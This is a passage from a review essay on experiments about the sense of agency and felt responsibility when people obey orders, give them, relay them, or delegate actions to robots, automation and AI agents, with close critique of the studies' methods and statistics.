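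Cadets may keep a strong sense of agency when they obey, or they may have a reduced one even when they are free to choose. Caspar and colleagues prefer the second reading because the cadets' free-choice scores were higher than the civilians', while the scores under orders did not differ significantly. But standard scores are not well suited to deciding between these readings, because they remove each person's overall level. A cadet who judged every gap to be short and one who judged every gap to be long would both score close to zero in both conditions. The scores show that choosing and obeying differed less for cadets than for civilians, but they are weak evidence about which condition accounts for this.

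A second study compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had trained for about five years and had learned to answer for their own actions and for the orders they gave. Only the senior cadets' time estimates differed between conditions, with an average score of −0.13 when choosing and 0.09 when obeying. New cadets had a smaller N1 brain response under orders, as in the first study. The response was large in senior cadets and small in privates, whether they were choosing or obeying.

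Caspar and colleagues suggest that learning to be accountable may restore a sense of agency that military life has weakened. They present this as tentative because they compared different people at one time rather than following the same cadets through training. The groups also differed in education, since senior cadets had master's degrees and privates needed only an elementary school certificate. New cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which counts against the alternative explanation that cadets with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay in the army.

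In *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) studied the question again using a brain scanner. They tested 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. This time binding was weaker under orders, and the researchers found no significant difference between cadets and civilians in how binding related to brain activity. Since this experiment also used a scanner, the scanner alone is unlikely to explain why orders had no average effect in 2021.

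The 2025 finding seems to contradict the 2020 result for new cadets, possibly because the two groups of cadets weren't comparable. According to Neuroscience News, the military participants in 2025 were officers trained to take responsibility. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, suggests in the same article that people who merely execute orders might respond differently. The 2025 cadets may therefore have been more like the senior cadets of 2020, who did show an effect. A moderate difference could also go undetected in groups of 19 and 24, so the claim that everyday environments have "minimal influence" on the brain's response needs more support.

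The project summary *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour* reports a follow-up experiment in which participants were ordered to give a shock and could refuse. Military participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed. This complicates the idea that obeying weakens agency while independence strengthens it. Refusing an order is surely a choice, so their sense of agency cannot have depended only on how independently they acted.

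### When a machine gives the instruction

An instruction can also come from a machine. In *When robots tell you what to do*, Barlas (2019) asked people to press a left or right key, either by their own choice or as instructed by another person or a small humanoid robot called Zora. In the first experiment, described in the slides for her later talk *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (2022), 60 people heard a tone after each press and estimated the time between the two. At the end of each block, they rated how much control they had felt. Half read that Zora decided for itself which key they should press, and half read that someone had programmed its instructions in advance.

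Binding was stronger and control ratings were higher when people chose freely than when they followed instructions. The ratings and estimates were similar whether the instruction came from the person or the robot, and Zora's supposed autonomy made no detectable difference. In a second experiment with 48 people, the key press changed the expression on a face, and Barlas again found no difference between human and robot instructions. People who thought the robot seemed more human gave higher control ratings after its instructions.

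These results suggest that the effect of orders may have little to do with authority. Few people would feel bound to obey a knee-high robot, yet its instructions reduced binding about as much as a person's. Instructions may instead reduce binding because they leave only one acceptable key to press. Barlas describes an earlier experiment in which people pressed keys to play piano chords, with one to four keys to choose from. When they had more options, they showed more binding and rated their control higher. The number of options can't explain everything, because Caspar and colleagues gave their military and civilian participants the same two keys in 2020 and found an effect in only some groups. But it could explain why a captain's uniform made no difference.

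Suppose an AI system recommends that the manager threaten the customer with court, and she writes and sends the letter herself. If Barlas's findings carry over, she may feel less agency than if the letter had been her own idea, and about as much as if a colleague had suggested it. It is far from certain that they do, because participants had to press the key that Zora named, whereas the manager can reject a recommendation and may be given reasons to weigh. If she considers it and agrees, she has made her own choice, though her position is closer to that of the participants if she accepts every recommendation without reading it. The participants' key presses also hurt nobody, so Barlas had no reason to ask who should be held responsible for the result.

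In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and others might get hurt. They worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI, or with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, even though they always made the decision themselves.

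The cadets' implicit sense of agency was higher in morally difficult cases than in easier ones, and they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI than when they worked without one. Because these are different comparisons, they don't show that AI advice strengthens the sense of agency while weakening felt responsibility. The cadets may also have given lower responsibility ratings because they reasonably thought they shared responsibility with the source of the advice, as suggested earlier.

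People may also not give a machine's advice the same weight as a person's. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites evidence that people often accept AI advice when the stakes are high, and may rate it as more capable than human guidance but still trust humans more on moral questions. Most of this evidence comes from single laboratory encounters. A manager who has followed an AI system's recommendations every day for a year may stop experiencing them as outside instructions.

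### What this implies for a delegator

Participants in these experiments always pressed the key themselves, while the experimenters varied who decided. A delegator makes the decision but leaves the action to someone or something else. The results give some indirect support to the idea that she still feels some agency. If the same movement feels less like one's own when another person has chosen it, then choosing must contribute something to the sense of agency, and a delegator still chooses.

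Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found a weaker sense of agency in people giving orders as well as in those receiving them. We therefore can't assume that choosing an action is enough to produce a sense of agency without making the movement, or that any agency the executor loses passes to the person who gave the order.

The choices in these experiments were also much more specific than the ones people make when they delegate. A student who pressed the key for a shock chose to shock a particular partner at a particular moment, and heard the tone within a second. A manager who tells an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices doesn't choose which customer to contact or when, and may not know that a given customer exists.

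## Does the person who gives the order feel responsible instead?

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a volunteer, an unemployed man of about fifty, who grew alarmed when the person he thought he was shocking stopped answering. The man asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said yes, and the man continued to the highest shock. He seems to have thought of responsibility as something he could hand over. If felt responsibility works this way, the person who gives an order should feel more of it as the person who obeys feels less.

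In a 2018 study of people giving orders, Caspar and colleagues described two hypotheses. The "socially optimistic" hypothesis predicts that a commander has a strong sense of agency and responsibility for what she orders, even if the executor does not. The "socially pessimistic" hypothesis predicts that neither does, because the commander did not carry out the act and the executor did not choose it. In that case, if the manager orders a colleague to threaten a customer with court, the letter might go out without anyone feeling responsible for it.

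The comparator account of the sense of agency favours the pessimistic hypothesis because it explains that sense by signals from a person's own movements. The inference account allows a more optimistic view.

### Leaders and followers

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, had already tested a simple case without any harm or real authority. Twenty-eight people worked in pairs. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked, and 100 to 600 ms later a tone signalled the follower to press her own key. One of them then estimated the interval either between the leader's press and the tone or between the tone and the follower's press. In a second experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, the follower's press produced another tone, adding a third interval to judge.

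In both experiments, leaders judged the first two intervals to be shorter than followers did. Pfister and colleagues concluded that a leader feels some agency over the follower's key press as well as her own tone. For the third interval, between the follower's press and the follower's tone, leaders and followers gave similar estimates. The leader's binding therefore seemed to extend to the follower's key press but not to the tone it produced.

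That would be a problem for delegators, who usually care about the outcome. The manager might feel some agency over her colleague pressing "send" and none over the customer receiving a threat. But the evidence for a boundary at that point is weak. The separate tests for each interval were one-sided, and three of the four that found a difference only just reached significance. A test of whether the difference between leaders and followers varied across the three intervals did not reach significance.

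A bigger problem is that there were no trials in which nobody acted to serve as a baseline, so the researchers compared leaders with followers. Followers were hurrying to react during the second interval. In the raw data from the first experiment, people markedly underestimated the intervals in every case except when followers judged their own reaction time. Some of the difference may therefore be because the interval seemed long to followers, rather than short to leaders. For the third interval, similar estimates could mean that neither person showed binding or that both did. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review, adopts the first interpretation and infers that followers had no sense of agency even over their own actions and effects. The comparison seems to be weak evidence for this, since both people might have been showing binding.

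If the boundary is real, it could have several causes. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the final tone may have come too long after the leader's press, that too much happened in between, or that the leader knew the follower had caused the tone. They also point out that only leaders could choose when to act, which may have strengthened their binding. Another review, *Social Agency as a continuum*, classes the result as vicarious agency, in which a person mistakenly attributes someone else's action to herself. But the leaders do not seem to have been mistaken, because in a questionnaire after the second experiment they mostly described the follower's action, correctly, as a response to their signal.

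Leaders in these experiments could only start a sequence, not decide what the follower would do. They always worked with another person (the next section covers a replication with a computer).

### Ordering a shock

Caspar and colleagues gave their commanders more power. In their first experiment, 36 women took part in groups of three, and the analysis covered 35 of them. Each took a turn as the commander, the executor (whom the researchers call the "agent") and the "victim". In one condition, the executor decided on each of 60 trials whether to give the victim a painful shock for an extra €0.05, while the commander sat and watched. In the other, the commander stood beside her and told her on each trial whether to give the shock, and both earned €0.05 per shock. In the 2016 experiments, the orders had come from the experimenter rather than another participant.

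As in the earlier experiments, both women estimated the time between the executor's key press and a tone. After the session, they rated how responsible they had felt in each role.

| Role | Average time estimate | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Executor choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander watching | 475 ms | Not reported |

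Executors judged the gap to be 50 ms longer under orders, as in the earlier work. Commanders gave almost the same estimate whether they gave the orders or only watched, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about four to one. By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when they decided that the victim should get a shock than when they watched someone else decide. Commanders' estimates were also significantly longer than those of executors who chose for themselves.

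The ratings support the other hypothesis. Commanders rated themselves about twice as responsible as executors who followed orders, and their ratings were not significantly lower than those of executors who chose freely. But the commanders reported feeling very responsible while showing no more binding than a bystander, which conflicts with both hypotheses' assumption that agency and responsibility go together.

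In the abstract, Caspar and colleagues report that commanders had a reduced sense of agency and conclude that neither commander nor executor felt agency for the effect. Both claims are based on the time estimates. They mention "implicit methods" there but do not report that commanders said they felt highly responsible. In the discussion, they go further and suggest that coercion may undermine responsibility in both roles, but the commanders' ratings do not support this.

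The researchers explain the mismatch by saying that commanders know they *should* feel responsible and therefore say that they do. This is possible, especially as the ratings came at the end of the session. But a commander who gives a high rating may be reporting what she thinks, with good reason, since she made every decision. Binding may also be insensitive to who made a decision, as some of the experiments on measurement suggested.

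Commanders might also have given longer estimates than free executors simply because they didn't press the key themselves. The executor moved her finger and felt the key go down, while the commander only spoke and then judged an interval that started with someone else's key press. Pfister's leaders showed no clear sign of binding for this kind of interval either.

Time estimates and reports can agree in other settings. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, an experiment on joint action, found no convincing binding in the sample as a whole. But among people paired with another person, those who agreed that they had pressed the button intentionally judged the delay to be shorter than those who disagreed. These people shared the physical task, so the result cannot settle what a commander feels when she only gives a spoken order.

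### Giving the commander a key to press

Caspar and colleagues designed a second experiment to deal with the problem of the missing movement. They tested 33 women and analysed the data from 31. The commander now had her own keyboard, with one key for "shock" and one for "no shock". When she pressed a key, an instruction appeared on the executor's screen. The executor then pressed a key, and the tone followed after the usual delay.

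This time the commander judged the interval between her own press and the tone. She wore headphones so that she could not hear the executor's key. The conditions differed in how far the commander's choice determined the outcome. In all of them the commander made a movement and the executor received an instruction, so neither of these could explain a difference in the results.

| Condition | Executor's time estimate | Executor's responsibility | Commander's responsibility |
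|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the commander's choice, and the executor must obey it | 413 ms | 37% | 90% |
| The screen shows a random instruction, and the executor must obey it | 411 ms | 36% | 64% |
| The screen shows the commander's choice, and the executor may ignore it | 372 ms | 83% | 42% |

The commanders' estimates, corrected for the true length of each interval, did not differ detectably between the three conditions. Caspar and colleagues took this as support for the pessimistic hypothesis. They argued that using another person to carry out a decision weakens a commander's agency, and that it makes no difference whether she speaks or presses a key.

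The experiment cannot show that commanders' sense of agency was weak, because they never judged an interval of the same kind after giving a shock themselves. Their agency could have been equally strong in all three conditions. The result does show that certainty of being obeyed did not measurably increase binding, but this finding is tentative because the interval included the executor's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable than usual. Caspar and colleagues point out that binding can occur at such delays, but the extra variation could still have hidden a small difference.

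The commanders' average rating fell from 90% to 42% when the executor could ignore the instruction, while the executors' average rose from 37% to 83%. The two averages add up to 127 points in the first case and 125 in the second. People were clearly not dividing a fixed 100% between them, but the responsibility that one role lost seems to have shifted to the other. This is close to what the optimistic hypothesis predicts for felt responsibility. It also counts somewhat against the idea that commanders claimed responsibility just to look good, although they may have thought it acceptable to claim less when someone else was free to refuse.

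The 64% rating is odd. When the instruction was random, commanders knew their choice made no difference to whether the victim got a shock. When executors were free to ignore the commander, they still followed her instruction on about two-thirds of trials. Yet commanders felt more responsible in the random condition. They may have given up responsibility more readily to another person than to chance. Money may also explain the difference, since commanders earned nothing from shocks when the executor was free to choose.

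Caspar and colleagues also looked at whether people order more harm than they are willing to inflict themselves. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.57 in 60 trials) than they gave as executors who could choose freely (29.23). In the second experiment, they ordered fewer shocks (31.32) than they gave (36.26). Commanders ordered almost the same number in both experiments, so the difference reversed because executors gave more shocks in the second.

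The researchers suggest that this was because victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision. An executor could give a shock that nobody had ordered, and the victim might assume the executor was only obeying. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested. So far, the two experiments give no consistent evidence that commanding makes people more willing to cause harm.

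Some findings about individual differences are weaker still. In the first experiment, women who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits showed a larger drop in binding from acting to commanding. The paper is inconsistent about which traits mattered, since the results point to impulsivity and poor control of behaviour, but the discussion attributes the effect to "primary" psychopathy, which means callousness. The second experiment could not test the relationship.

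All the women knew they would play all three roles. Someone who gives shocks now and will receive them later may feel that everybody has agreed to share the blame, an arrangement that a permanent boss doesn't have with her staff.

### People in the middle

Managers often pass on decisions that somebody above them has made. The best-known evidence that this makes harm easier comes from a variation of Milgram's obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) calls it the "non-trigger position". The volunteer read out the word pairs for the memory test while an accomplice of Milgram's, posing as another volunteer, gave the shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 continued to the maximum voltage, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline version, in which volunteers gave the shocks themselves.

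These volunteers did a supporting job and did not relay an order, so they were not quite intermediaries. They weren't commanders either, because the procedure had already fixed the shocks and they could decide only whether to keep taking part. In 2018, however, Caspar and colleagues described the volunteer as watching another person carry out his decision.

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's conditions and found that this kind of indirectness was one of eight factors that influenced obedience. However, only the non-trigger condition involved it, so the finding depends on 40 people. Those 40 people also had a companion who gave every shock without objecting. In another variation, where companions urged the volunteer to obey while he gave the shocks himself, 29 of 40 people went to the end. Having a companion may therefore explain some of the increase in obedience.

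Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, cite Milgram's work and a 1974 experiment by Kilham and Mann as evidence that intermediaries are more likely to obey harmful orders than people who carry out the harm or who give the orders. Even if that is right, obedience doesn't show how responsible people feel. An intermediary may obey because she feels less responsible, because she finds her own task less unpleasant, or because she thinks the harm would continue without her.

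In the 2022 experiments, intermediaries reported how responsible they felt. Participants pressed a button marked "shock" or "no shock", and an executor whom they could see on a screen pressed the corresponding button. Participants could also see the victim's hand twitch on live video. As commanders, they heard "you can decide" before each choice, while as intermediaries they heard an order from the experimenter and had to pass it on. In both roles, they made the same movement and earned €0.05 per shock.

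The two main studies tested 40 people in a brain scanner and 48 people using electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intermediaries rated their responsibility at about 56% in both. Commanders with a human executor rated theirs at 81% in the scanner study and 75.6% in the EEG study. Passing on an order therefore left people feeling less responsible than making the decision did, but they still felt considerable responsibility. In each study, ten people acted on that feeling by deliberately refusing to pass on some of the orders to give a shock.

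The EEG study also measured binding by asking participants to estimate the time between their own button press and a tone. Their estimates did not differ between roles, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 28 to one. As in 2018, the person's part in the decision changed how responsible she said she was but did not change binding.

This is stronger evidence of no difference than the 2018 study offered, but it comes from only 28 of the 48 people. The researchers discarded the time estimates of 14 people because they had ordered almost no shocks, or almost nothing but shocks, in at least one condition. The result therefore leaves out people who refuse nearly every chance to hurt a stranger for money, and they may well feel unusually responsible for what they order.

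The 2022 study had no condition in which participants gave the shocks themselves, so it can compare commanders with intermediaries but can't show that either has less agency than someone who acts directly. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the EEG results, saying that agency could have been equally low or equally high in both roles. But in the general discussion they say that commanders experience reduced agency. Their support for this is the 2018 comparison between speaking an order and pressing a key, which has the problems described above.

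For brain activity in people who gave the shocks directly, the researchers used data from an earlier scanner study with different participants. People who had freely chosen to give a shock showed more activity than commanders of a human executor in areas that researchers associate with social perception and empathy. On a more specific measure, a pattern of activity that responds to the sight of bodies in pain, free executors differed clearly only from intermediaries, and the comparison with commanders was inconclusive. These are measures of a person's response to someone else's pain, and she may feel sorry for a victim without feeling that she caused the harm.

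### A robot at the end of the chain

Commanders in the 2022 study gave orders to a human executor in some blocks and to a robot in others. The robot, a mechanical device that did not look human, pressed whichever button the commander had selected. Caspar and colleagues expected commanders to feel more agency with the robot, because they could not share responsibility with a machine that has no intentions.

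The binding results did not support this prediction, since time estimates were no different with the robot than with a person. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the intervals included the executor's response time, which may differ between a person and a device.

In the EEG study, commanders rated their own responsibility higher when a robot carried out the order (86.2%) than when a human did (75.6%). In the scanner study, the ratings were 82% and 81%, and the difference was inconclusive. It is unclear why the executor mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other.

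The P3, an electrical brain response measured about 340 to 440 ms after the tone, was stronger when people saw the victim receive a shock than when they saw no shock. This difference was greater for commanders of the robot than for commanders of the human. Caspar and colleagues infer that people process a victim's pain more fully when they cannot shift responsibility to another person. However, two later brain responses to the victim's pain showed no clear difference between robot and human, and the scanner study found no significant differences between the three conditions. That study had only 23 usable scans and could reliably detect only large effects.

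A simpler possibility is that an unfamiliar machine held people's attention. A third study, with usable EEG data from 20 people, partly addresses this because a robot carried out the orders in every condition. The P3 response to a painful shock was about twice as large when people decided for themselves as when they relayed an order. Deciding therefore seems to matter even when the executor is always a machine, though having a choice could also make people pay closer attention. Without a human executor, the study could not repeat the comparison between human and robot.

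Commanders in the EEG study who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, with a correlation of −0.39. Those who judged the interval to be longer, which suggests weaker agency, ordered more. Both results fit the view that feeling responsible restrains people. But commanders rated their responsibility at the end of each block, so ordering many shocks could also have led them to give lower ratings, because they had a motive to deny responsibility.

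The robot's main limitation as a model of an AI agent is that it had no discretion. It could press only the button the commander had chosen, whereas the manager's AI agent picks the customer and writes the threat. Her position is somewhat like that of the 2018 commanders whose executors could ignore them. Those commanders rated their responsibility at 42%. Whether her rating would fall that far may depend on whether she sees the agent as making choices or as a device that sometimes produces the wrong letter.

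## Does telling a machine to act weaken the sense of agency?

Software can do far more for the office manager than the robot in the shock task did for its commander. It can suggest wording while she writes the letter herself, or work from the same list of unpaid invoices so that either of them might deal with a given customer. It can also send the letter by itself after she tells it to, and only this third arrangement is full delegation. Researchers have studied each arrangement with different tasks and measures, and the results do not all agree.

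### When a machine helps

*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) was the first paper to use intentional binding to study computer users. One of its experiments varied how much the computer assisted people. According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people could still feel a sense of agency with a little help, but a lot of help weakened it even when it got them to their goal. Schreiner and colleagues had found that people claimed agency whenever a target signalled success, whether or not they had hit it. Success may no longer be enough for people to claim agency when an obvious helper could be credited instead.

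Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied a more realistic task in a flight simulator. Participants supervised an aircraft until another plane came into conflict with its route. Resolving the conflict meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. Feedback then showed whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. The simulator automated this sequence to four different degrees, according to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019). As automation increased, participants judged the gap between the button press and the feedback to be longer, so binding gradually weakened. Berberian and colleagues also report that binding was related to what participants said about their agency, a relationship that many other experiments have failed to find.

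The graded design shows that the amount of automation matters, but not which part of it matters. Automation can take over a decision, such as picking the heading, or a movement, such as turning the wheel. If software drafts the manager's letter and leaves her to send it, she loses mainly decisions about wording, and the flight task doesn't show whether losing those would weaken her sense of agency as much as losing the final click. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review by Limerick, Coyle and Moore, describes the balance between help and agency as especially important where a human supervisor has to answer for the failures of a partly automated system.

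Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, controlled the amount of help more exactly. They asked 24 people to steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick, and the system combined their steering with its own:

direction of the arm = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command

The parameter *α* set the robot's share of the steering command. At 0, the person steered alone. At 0.25, the robot contributed a quarter of the command, and at 1, the arm headed straight for the object whichever way the person pushed the joystick. The person always kept some control, because the arm moved only while they used the joystick and mostly went at the speed they set.

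After trying each of five values of *α*, participants rated four statements about their sense of agency, such as that the arm had obeyed their will or that they had caused its movement. All four ratings fell as *α* rose. The arm also took shorter paths at high values of *α*, so people tended to feel the least agency when it performed best. The correlation between path length and the average rating was 0.52, although this calculation treats each person's five scores as if they came from different people.

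The participants' ratings reflected a real loss of control, since the arm followed their steering less at high values of *α*. They also didn't all want as much control as possible. When Collier and colleagues gave them a dial to set *α*, they kept it near 1 in about a fifth of trials and at 0 in fewer than 5%. It stayed near 0.5 in just over half the trials, but the dial started there, so this is weak evidence of what they preferred.

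More automation can increase the sense of agency, as it did in four studies that Collier and colleagues cite. In one of them, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), people credited themselves with the improvement that assistance produced, even when they knew about it. Help may feel like skill when it carries out a person's own movement more accurately, but like interference when it overrides her steering. The mismatch between the movement she commands and the movement the arm makes could explain the difference, and Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle between the two as a running estimate of lost agency. They base this measure on the comparator account, so it would be of little use for a letter that an AI agent sends.

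### When a machine might act first

When someone collapses in a crowd, each bystander may assume that another has already called an ambulance. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it could also occur when the other party is a machine. If a manager and her AI agent can both chase an invoice, she may feel less in control of what happens to it even when she acts herself.

Beyer and colleagues (2017) tested this situation in the laboratory, in an experiment that Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) describe in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. Participants watched a ball roll down a slope and had to press a button to stop it before it crashed off the end. In some trials they worked alone. In others they believed that a partner in the next room could also stop the ball, but a program controlled the partner's moves. Participants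 reported less control over the outcome when they had a partner. Beyer and colleagues suggest that having to think about what someone else might do makes it harder to decide whether to act, which leaves people feeling less in control of the result.

Ciardo and colleagues (2020) replaced the human partner with Cozmo, a toy robot. A balloon on a screen swelled towards a pin, and either the participant or the robot could stop it from bursting. Participants rated their control lower when they worked with Cozmo, much as they did with a human partner, but not when they worked with a mechanical pump. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that a machine reduces people's sense of control only if they see it as having intentions. This is plausible, but a robot and a pump differ in many other ways, and people may have paid more attention to the robot.

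Le and colleagues removed the physical robot and added a measure of binding. Participants in their online experiments watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. In some blocks of trials they worked with "Bobby", a program shown on screen as a smiling face. Bobby stepped in on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

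When the participant pressed the key, a tone sounded at once and the circle turned green about a second later. She reproduced this interval by holding down the space bar, then rated her control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers divided the reproduced interval by the true one, so a lower ratio means more binding. They dropped trials in which the participant had not acted, so people did not give lower ratings just because Bobby had acted first.

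| Condition | Interval ratio, first experiment (123 people) | Control rating, first experiment | Interval ratio, second experiment (102 people) | Control rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.98 | 69 | 0.89 | 72 |
| Bobby watches but cannot act | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 70 |
| Bobby can act | 0.91 | 63 | 0.84 | 62 |

A partner who could act lowered people's ratings of control but increased binding. These results conflict if both measure the sense of agency. The evidence for the drop in ratings is stronger. Ratings fell modestly, by five and ten points, but this matches the earlier results with humans and robots. The two experiments together favoured a drop in ratings by more than a thousand to one, but a difference in binding by only about three to one.

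The second experiment also tested whether Bobby's presence alone could produce either effect. It did not lower ratings of control. People felt about as much control when Bobby watched as when they were alone, and significantly less when Bobby could act. The results do not show whether the same is true of binding, although Le and colleagues conclude that it too increased only because Bobby could act. Binding with a watching Bobby fell between the other two conditions and did not differ clearly from either. Its difference from binding with an active Bobby was not significant, and the Bayes factor leaned towards no difference.

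Le and colleagues also ran a joint analysis to confirm that the two measures had moved in opposite directions. However, binding had values around 1 and the ratings had values around 70, and they did not put them on a common scale. The ratings would dominate the analysis, so it would have given almost the same result if binding had not changed at all. The case for opposite effects therefore depends on the separate tests, where the evidence about binding is weaker.

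### Why might the two measures diverge?

Le and colleagues offer a different explanation for each measure. They think ratings fall for the reason Beyer and colleagues gave, which is that people consciously consider what the partner may do. They suggest that binding rises because the partner gives people another option. A person on her own has to stop the circle or lose the maximum, but a person with a partner can leave the job to Bobby, so if she stops the circle herself, she has chosen to do so.

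Barlas's piano-chord experiment supports a link between options and binding, but having more keys also raised people's control ratings. An extra option should therefore have raised control ratings among Bobby's partners too. The explanation works only if the effort of thinking about Bobby outweighed that increase. This is possible, but nobody measured the effort or how many options people thought they had.

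The result could also depend on which trials remained in the analysis. Participants acted on about 82% of trials when alone, but on 68% and 66% with an active Bobby. They may have hesitated or been inattentive on the trials that dropped out, which would leave trials on which they acted more decisively. Le and colleagues found that how often a person acted did not predict their binding. This is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison between people cannot show whether the remaining trials were unusual for each person.

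The tone may also have mattered more to participants when Bobby could act. Its pitch depended on whether the participant, Bobby or nobody had stopped the circle, so participants with an active partner could use it to learn who had acted first. They may therefore have listened more closely and judged the interval differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people who work alone a second option, such as letting the circle stop by itself for a small fixed penalty. If binding increased without a partner, the extra choice would be the likely cause.

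Some of the fall in ratings may also have been accurate, because the question was about the outcome and participants had slightly less power over it when Bobby was present. They could always press the key, as Le and colleagues point out, but they could no longer be sure of keeping the circle growing for as long as they wanted. The researchers describe the experiments as a study of diffusion of responsibility, but nobody asked participants who was responsible for the lost points, so the results bear on felt responsibility only indirectly.

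If the ratings carry over to office work, the manager would feel less control over chasing an invoice herself when her AI agent could have done it instead. The ratings don't show how she would feel if the agent chased it on her orders.

### When a machine acts on an instruction

Didion and colleagues adapted an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which a leader's key press prompted a follower to act, and put a computer in the follower's place. In Study 1, the participant pressed a key and heard a beep, the computer said a direction in a synthetic voice, and a square on the screen moved that way. The three intervals between these events each lasted between 200 and 700 ms. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. On each trial, they estimated one of the three intervals.

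The 35 people in the analysis judged the interval between their key press and the beep to be relatively short, the one between the beep and the voice about average, and the one between the voice and the movement relatively long. Whether they had chosen the direction made no detectable difference.

Moving a square serves no purpose, so in Study 2 the researchers turned the task into a simple game. A ghost-like character moved left or right and won or lost ten points. The researchers removed the beep, so the key press led straight to the computer's voice. After every 18 trials, they asked participants to what extent they had caused the character's movement in the last round, on a scale from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

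Among the 47 people in the analysis, the mean error was −41.9 ms for the interval between the key press and the voice, and +30.6 ms for the interval between the voice and the movement. Only the first differed significantly from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. Yet when people had chosen the direction, they mostly said they had caused the movement. The researchers infer that designers cannot rely on users' feelings and should build systems that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility.

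The time estimates cannot support the first half of this conclusion. Longer intervals tend to produce larger underestimates. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a line that predicted each error from the length of the interval, then analysed the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted errors. These residuals average zero over all the trials used to fit the line, so if one kind of interval averages below zero, the other must average above it.

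Suppose people underestimated two equally long intervals, the first by 150 ms and the second by 78 ms. The line would predict an error of −114 ms for each, leaving residuals of −36 and +36 ms. Both intervals would have seemed shorter than they were, but the residuals would suggest binding only for the first. The published values do not cancel exactly, perhaps because the researchers removed some trials after fitting the line. A residual of zero means only that the error was typical for this experiment, not that binding was absent.

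Didion and colleagues mention that the raw errors in Study 1 gave a similar pattern. That would help to show that the intervals differed, but not that people felt no agency over the outcome, because raw errors also need a suitable comparison (as explained in the section on measurement). The two intervals in Study 2 did differ by about 72 ms, but the first began with the participant's own hand movement and ended with a voice, while the second began with a voice and ended with something the participant saw. A spoken word also takes time, so people may have started timing the second interval at different points in the word.

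The experiments also can't show that instructing the computer reduced participants' sense of agency over the character's movement, because no participant ever moved the character directly. Participants also never estimated the whole time between their own key press and the movement. The second interval, between the computer's voice and the character's movement, contained no action by the participant, so she could have felt entirely responsible for where the character went without perceiving those two events as close together.

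People's answers about whether they had caused the movement are more informative. In both conditions, the character moved only if the participant pressed a key. But when participants pressed the space bar, they mostly said that they had not caused the movement, even if the computer happened to win them the points. They evidently took the question to be about who had determined which movement occurred. A manager who only tells her agent to chase the unpaid invoices is like someone who presses the space bar, so she may deny causing the threatening letter it sends. If she had named the customer and dictated the threat, she might say that she caused it, even though the agent sent it.

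Participants who could choose the direction picked the one that earned points in more than 99% of trials, so the researchers had too few bad outcomes to analyse. We therefore don't know whether people who give a specific instruction still claim to have caused the outcome when it is bad. The statistical test for the ratings also assumes that the answers are independent, but the same people answered in every condition. The researchers recommend "friction" to make users reflect, but neither study tested it.

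Didion and colleagues describe a similar split between binding and judgement in an earlier experiment by Obhi and Hall. People who shared a task with a computer did not show the binding that appeared when two people shared it, but they did claim agency after learning that they had caused the outcome. How people give instructions may also matter, since other work that Didion and colleagues cite found a weaker sense of agency when people used spoken commands. That would affect people who talk to their AI agents instead of typing.

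### Binding when nobody gives an instruction

In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) found binding when people merely watched a machine act. We would not expect this if a lack of binding showed that people feel no agency over what a machine does. They built a "ghost button" that a computer could lower as if an invisible finger had pressed it. Participants watched the button go down, heard a tone 250 ms later, and used a clock face to report when the tone had sounded. In the baseline trials, the tone came at a random moment and the button did not move.

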